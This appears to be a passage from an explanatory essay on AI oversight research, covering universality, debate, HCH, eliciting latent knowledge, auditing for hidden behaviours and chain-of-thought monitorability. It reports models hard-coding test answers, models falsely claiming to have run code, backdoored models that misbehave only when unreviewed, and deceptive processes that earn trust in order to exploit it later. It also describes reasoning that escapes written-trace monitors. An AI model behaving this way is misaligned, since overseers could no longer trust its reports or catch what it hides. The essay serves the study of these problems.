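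So the value of inspection depended on how the behaviour had got into the model, even though the behaviours were the same. This fits Hubinger's worry only loosely, because the models were not much like lookup tables: before their training against confession, they often described their hidden behaviour when asked. The agent also caused some of the failures. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. An inspection tool picked out features related to the format of such problems, but the agent didn't work out what the model was doing. The most successful tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat.

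Inspection looks more promising when auditors have a copy of the model from before the relevant training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training, and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. But the earlier copy is part of the training record. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that such narrow training changes a small part of the model that is relatively easy to interpret, so behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

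An auditor who has only the finished model can instead train it a little more. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small, random share of the parameters. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up more readily. They tested this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers, and five controls that never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to tell the two groups apart. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished every misbehaving model from its control, although none of the training examples included the trigger.

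The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately put in. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When it was trained on examples of this and only 5% of its parameters could change, it scored 64% as high for the behaviour as when all of them could. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large-scale search had failed to find in the model.

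These results are encouraging for cases like RSA-2048, because the auditors didn't need to know the trigger. But they did have to guess the behaviour, which a universal overseer wouldn't have to do. They also needed another model or behaviour for comparison. When they compared the five misbehaving models with each other, they couldn't pick out the one whose hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

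## Whether amplification or debate could be universal

Even if researchers agree on a definition, they still have to find an overseer that meets it. *Towards formalizing universality* splits this search into an idealised question and a practical one.

In the idealised version, the overseer A[C] depends only on C's complexity. It can't look at C, but we assume it can search perfectly. One candidate is a debate between perfect debaters, which gets longer as C gets more complex. Another is max-HCH, a variant of HCH in which perfect search finds the answers that the humans would rate highest.

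Perfect search makes the goal more plausible. Whether a dam is safe may depend on its concrete, on the rock beneath it or on how its operators are paid, and a different computation could specialise in each. An overseer that had to repeat all their work would need far more resources than any one of them. But a perfect debater finds the most important consideration without using any resources, and the judge only has to follow one line of argument. Christiano hoped that a debate of n rounds would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation, meaning switches between checking whether some move works and checking whether it works against every reply.

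In practice nobody can search perfectly, so A[C] also gets C as a hint. C usually consists of training a neural network and then running it on new inputs. Developers could train the debaters together with the network and let them cite training examples. Or the humans in HCH could use interpretability tools to see what the network is computing and how this relates to its data. Christiano expected each practical version to fail unless its idealised counterpart was universal, and even then to need some further mechanism. The post still concentrates on the idealised question, to find out what universality needs before dealing with algorithms.

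### Reasoning that is hard to follow

The post describes four kinds of computation that an overseer might struggle to dominate. In the first three, the computation C searches for a program f that correctly answers old questions, then runs f on new ones.

Suppose f makes predictions about a poker game through short deductions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer has to find out whether the axioms are true. If HCH can see the old questions and answers, it can follow f's deductions and work out how probable those answers would be if the axioms held. Say HCH starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the axiom about Bob is true, and the result of each of ten past hands is twice as likely if the axiom is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. HCH can then repeat f's deductions on the new question.

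The second case is the program that simulates Alice and Bob in a room atom by atom. HCH can use the same method to learn that the physics is accurate, but it also has to get from atoms to facts about people. Christiano suggests searching over "bridging" hypotheses about which arrangements of atoms correspond to, for instance, Alice being angry. A good hypothesis would explain things we already know about people. The hope is that finding one isn't much harder than finding the physics, because a simulation that predicts what people do must already contain part of the correspondence.

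In the third, deliberately strange case, f forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row and its matching column stand for a statement. The entry in row i and column j represents the probability that statements i and j are both true, so the diagonal entries give the probabilities of single statements. The table must obey certain rules of probability. For example, if i and j together imply k, then "i and j" can't be more probable than "i and k". The table must also be positive semidefinite, which here means that no weighted sum of the statements has a negative expected square. f picks the table with the largest determinant among those that satisfy these rules and uses its top left entry as the forecast.

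We can work this out for three statements, which are "it rained", "the street is wet" and one that we know is true. With no other information, the method gives rain a probability of 1/2, a wet street 1/2 and both together 1/4, as if they were independent. If we add that rain always makes the street wet, it gives rain 1/3 and a wet street 2/3, as if the three combinations that are still possible were equally likely. These answers are sensible, but someone who saw only the numbers and the instruction to maximise a determinant might not guess that the numbers were about rain.

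The overseer can easily learn that f forecasts well, but it also has to work out what the other entries mean and whether to believe them. A mathematical argument for the method might help, but finding it could be harder than finding f, and Christiano doubts that every good method has one. So the overseer has to rely on f's record. A Bayesian will look for a simpler explanation of that record than "f happens to forecast well". Perhaps the rows stand for particular facts, and real situations tend to match tables with large determinants. This would explain both why the table obeys the rules and why the forecasts are accurate, so it may have a higher prior probability than two separate explanations. Christiano calls this "pretty speculative", partly because he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that fits the case.

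In the last case, C contains a process f that designs a new reasoning process g, which may have almost no track record. Similarly, a programmer might write a program that searches for proofs and runs them through a proof checker, and trust it after modest testing because there is a good reason to expect it to work. The overseer has to learn that reason. If the overseer already dominates f, it knows whatever justifies f's confidence in g. It then faces the original problem again with g, but starts with f's knowledge as well as its own. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case, and much more worried about programs that work but are opaque.

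Adam Shimi pointed out that the argument relies on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Christiano's Bayesian needs a fairly short account of what a heuristic's internal quantities stand for, but not a proof that the heuristic works. Shimi believes the conjecture, but nobody has shown that such an account always exists.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, raised a different difficulty. If a process has made many true statements, its statements might always be true, or they might be true only where we can check them. Both hypotheses fit every check equally well, so further checks never change the odds between them. Dai worried that the second hypothesis could keep a probability of almost 50%, in a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Even if that probability were 10%, twenty independent judgements would all be right only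 about 12% of the time.

Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and replied that a process that is right only where we check is probably not catastrophic. It would be catastrophic if it had a goal of its own and told the truth to earn trust that it would later exploit. Its statements would then not reveal everything going on inside it, and an overseer that dominates it must know what they leave out. The reply narrows the problem a lot, but doesn't explain how the overseer would recognise such a process.

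### Malicious computation inside HCH

The overseer may have the same problem too. *Towards formalizing universality* notes that in a large enough group of people, ideas compete and spread, and this selection can produce systems with "beliefs" of their own. The HCH tree could include far more people than have ever lived. So even if each person sees only questions they can handle safely, the tree as a whole might contain something malicious.

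Christiano's remedy is a filter that takes a transcript of everything HCH did to answer a question and looks for the argument that would best show something wrong with it. The filter then checks whether the transcript is unacceptable in light of that argument. If it is, HCH returns a blank symbol instead of its answer. A filtered version of HCH carries out both steps and applies the same filter to its own subquestions. Christiano hopes that any computation that attacks HCH "knows" why the attack should work. If so, a filter that dominates every computation a smaller HCH can host also "knows" why the attack should work.

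The filter runs each check three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose an HCH computation of a given size goes bad with probability ε, whatever the question, and a check takes k times as much computation, so that it fails with probability of about kε. If the three checks fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

3(kε)²(1 − kε) + (kε)³ ≈ 3k²ε²

With ε = 0.001 and k = 10, one check fails 1% of the time, and the majority fails about 0.03% of the time.

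This calculation doesn't cover a deliberate attack. All three checks read the same transcript, and an attacker who can influence it will aim at a weakness they share. If a particular transcript fools each check 90% of the time, it fools the majority about 97% of the time, so voting is worse than using a single check. Against such an attack, the scheme depends on the filter being universal, which is what we wanted to establish.

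### Arguments too long to check

Real debaters can't search perfectly either, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose it defends a false conclusion with a hundred-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but has to choose a step to dispute, and if it guesses, it has a 1% chance of finding the wrong one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

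*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the faulty step. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. If we treat the steps as independent, the whole argument has a probability of only about 37%. The prover can't object to this because it can't find a step where 99% is wrong.

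An honest prover, however, can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the result much. The hundred-step argument isn't stable, because lowering each estimate to 98% cuts the total from 37% to 13%. Even without stability, an honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument, so the protocol stays safe, but it may fail to establish some true claims.

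Debate may fall short even when a debater wins honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater that makes only honest statements allowed by its task can still disclose through the transcript information that it shouldn't.

These protocols help close the gap between perfect and practical debaters. But they work by breaking a claim into subclaims, and some of what a network has learned may not break down into anything a person can judge.

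### Inaccessible information

By June 2020 Christiano was calling such knowledge "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if we can check it ourselves, or if a model trained on things we can check also reports it correctly. For example, we can check what Alice says but not what she is thinking. Similarly, a bank statement doesn't settle how much money we really have.

A model that predicts Alice's words well probably has some representation of her thoughts. If we train it to describe those thoughts, we can only reward its answers for being plausible and consistent with each other. The model could earn that reward by describing the representation accurately or by predicting which answer its trainers would rate highest. The second may be simpler to learn because it needs no new machinery for translating the representation into words.

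Christiano didn't think it very plausible that amplification or debate could be enough on its own for arbitrarily capable systems. Amplification would never produce some of the inaccessible knowledge, so the distilled models would never report it. A reader asked whether Christiano was becoming more pessimistic about amplification. Christiano said no, explaining that the aim was to pin down the hard cases, which would probably be hard for other approaches too, and that amplification was still by far the best concrete strategy.

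*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault with the help of a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The model must in some sense contain information about these changes, or it couldn't predict the picture. So the developers add a "reporter", which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and train it on cases people can judge with confidence.

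At least two reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts the model's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when the system tampers with the vault in a way that no person would notice.

The obvious remedy is to help people judge harder cases, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and amplification do this as well as possible. Even that may not be enough, because gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, may discover some things with less compute than any process of explicit reasoning. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available compute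 allows, but it would still miss tampering that relies on something this person doesn't know.

This undermines the hope that A[C] need be only slightly more powerful than C. With enough extra computation the overseer might catch up, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that requires few resources beyond those needed to train an unsafe system, because otherwise careful developers will fall behind.

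They also consider letting people adopt whatever picture of the world gives the best predictions, even if ordinary science would never have found it. However, that picture may contain no diamonds or robbers. It would be like being given the program that simulates our universe and having to find ourselves in it. This is the same bridging problem as in Alice and Bob's room. People might recognise the right bridge when they saw it, but the report gives no general procedure for telling whether a bridge is correct. The report also asks for less than universality does, since the reporter only has to avoid clearly wrong answers to straightforward questions.

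### What training on behaviour can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem. In the paper, an answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable agent will learn to reproduce the evaluator's guesses, including the mistakes.

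Their main result covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label every piece of code in the training set correctly, but miss a subtle bug in code written to deceive. An agent that predicts whether the code works and an agent that predicts what the engineer will say both get perfect scores in training. If the training method doesn't favour one capable agent over another, it may produce either one. So a method of this kind that depends only on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent.

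The title is stronger than the theorem, which shows that a dishonest agent is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and one that reliably favoured honest agents would avoid this problem. However, the theorem also makes the developers' task easier by assuming that they and the agent describe the world using the same variables, so the problem of the missing diamonds and robbers does not arise.

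A universal evaluator would remove much of the danger. It would know whatever the agent knew, so an agent that merely predicted the evaluator's answers would hide nothing from it. But developers would also need such an evaluator for the situations the agent meets after training.

The theorem also leaves open whether developers could succeed by using a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from interpretability tools in future work.

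### Looking at how a model reasons

The easiest evidence to read has been the text that many models write while working through a problem, but this text is becoming a less complete record of that work. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

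One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure for earlier models was at most about 6 minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent. An overseer that relied on written reasoning would then see less and less of what C does.

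The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report on the diamond vault, now works on the networks themselves. One of its researchers says ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically, even if it has never done so in a test, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This goal is narrower than knowing everything the model knows.

ARC's estimators must not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose we score each number up to a billion +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and a thousand of these scores average 0.1. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 0.1 for the average of all billion scores. An estimator like ARC's might instead start from the default that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. The thousand known scores would then raise its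 estimate from zero to only 0.0000001. Under the same rule, good behaviour on a thousand tests would be very little evidence about untested inputs.

ARC has an estimator for simple networks with random weights that is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that the estimator has to account for. ARC plans to record this structure as it appears during training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could end up scrambled this way, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. This also supports Hubinger's view that the overseer needs to see the training.

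This part of the work is at an early stage, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as with the fake diamond on camera. Nobody has managed to state that idea as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.
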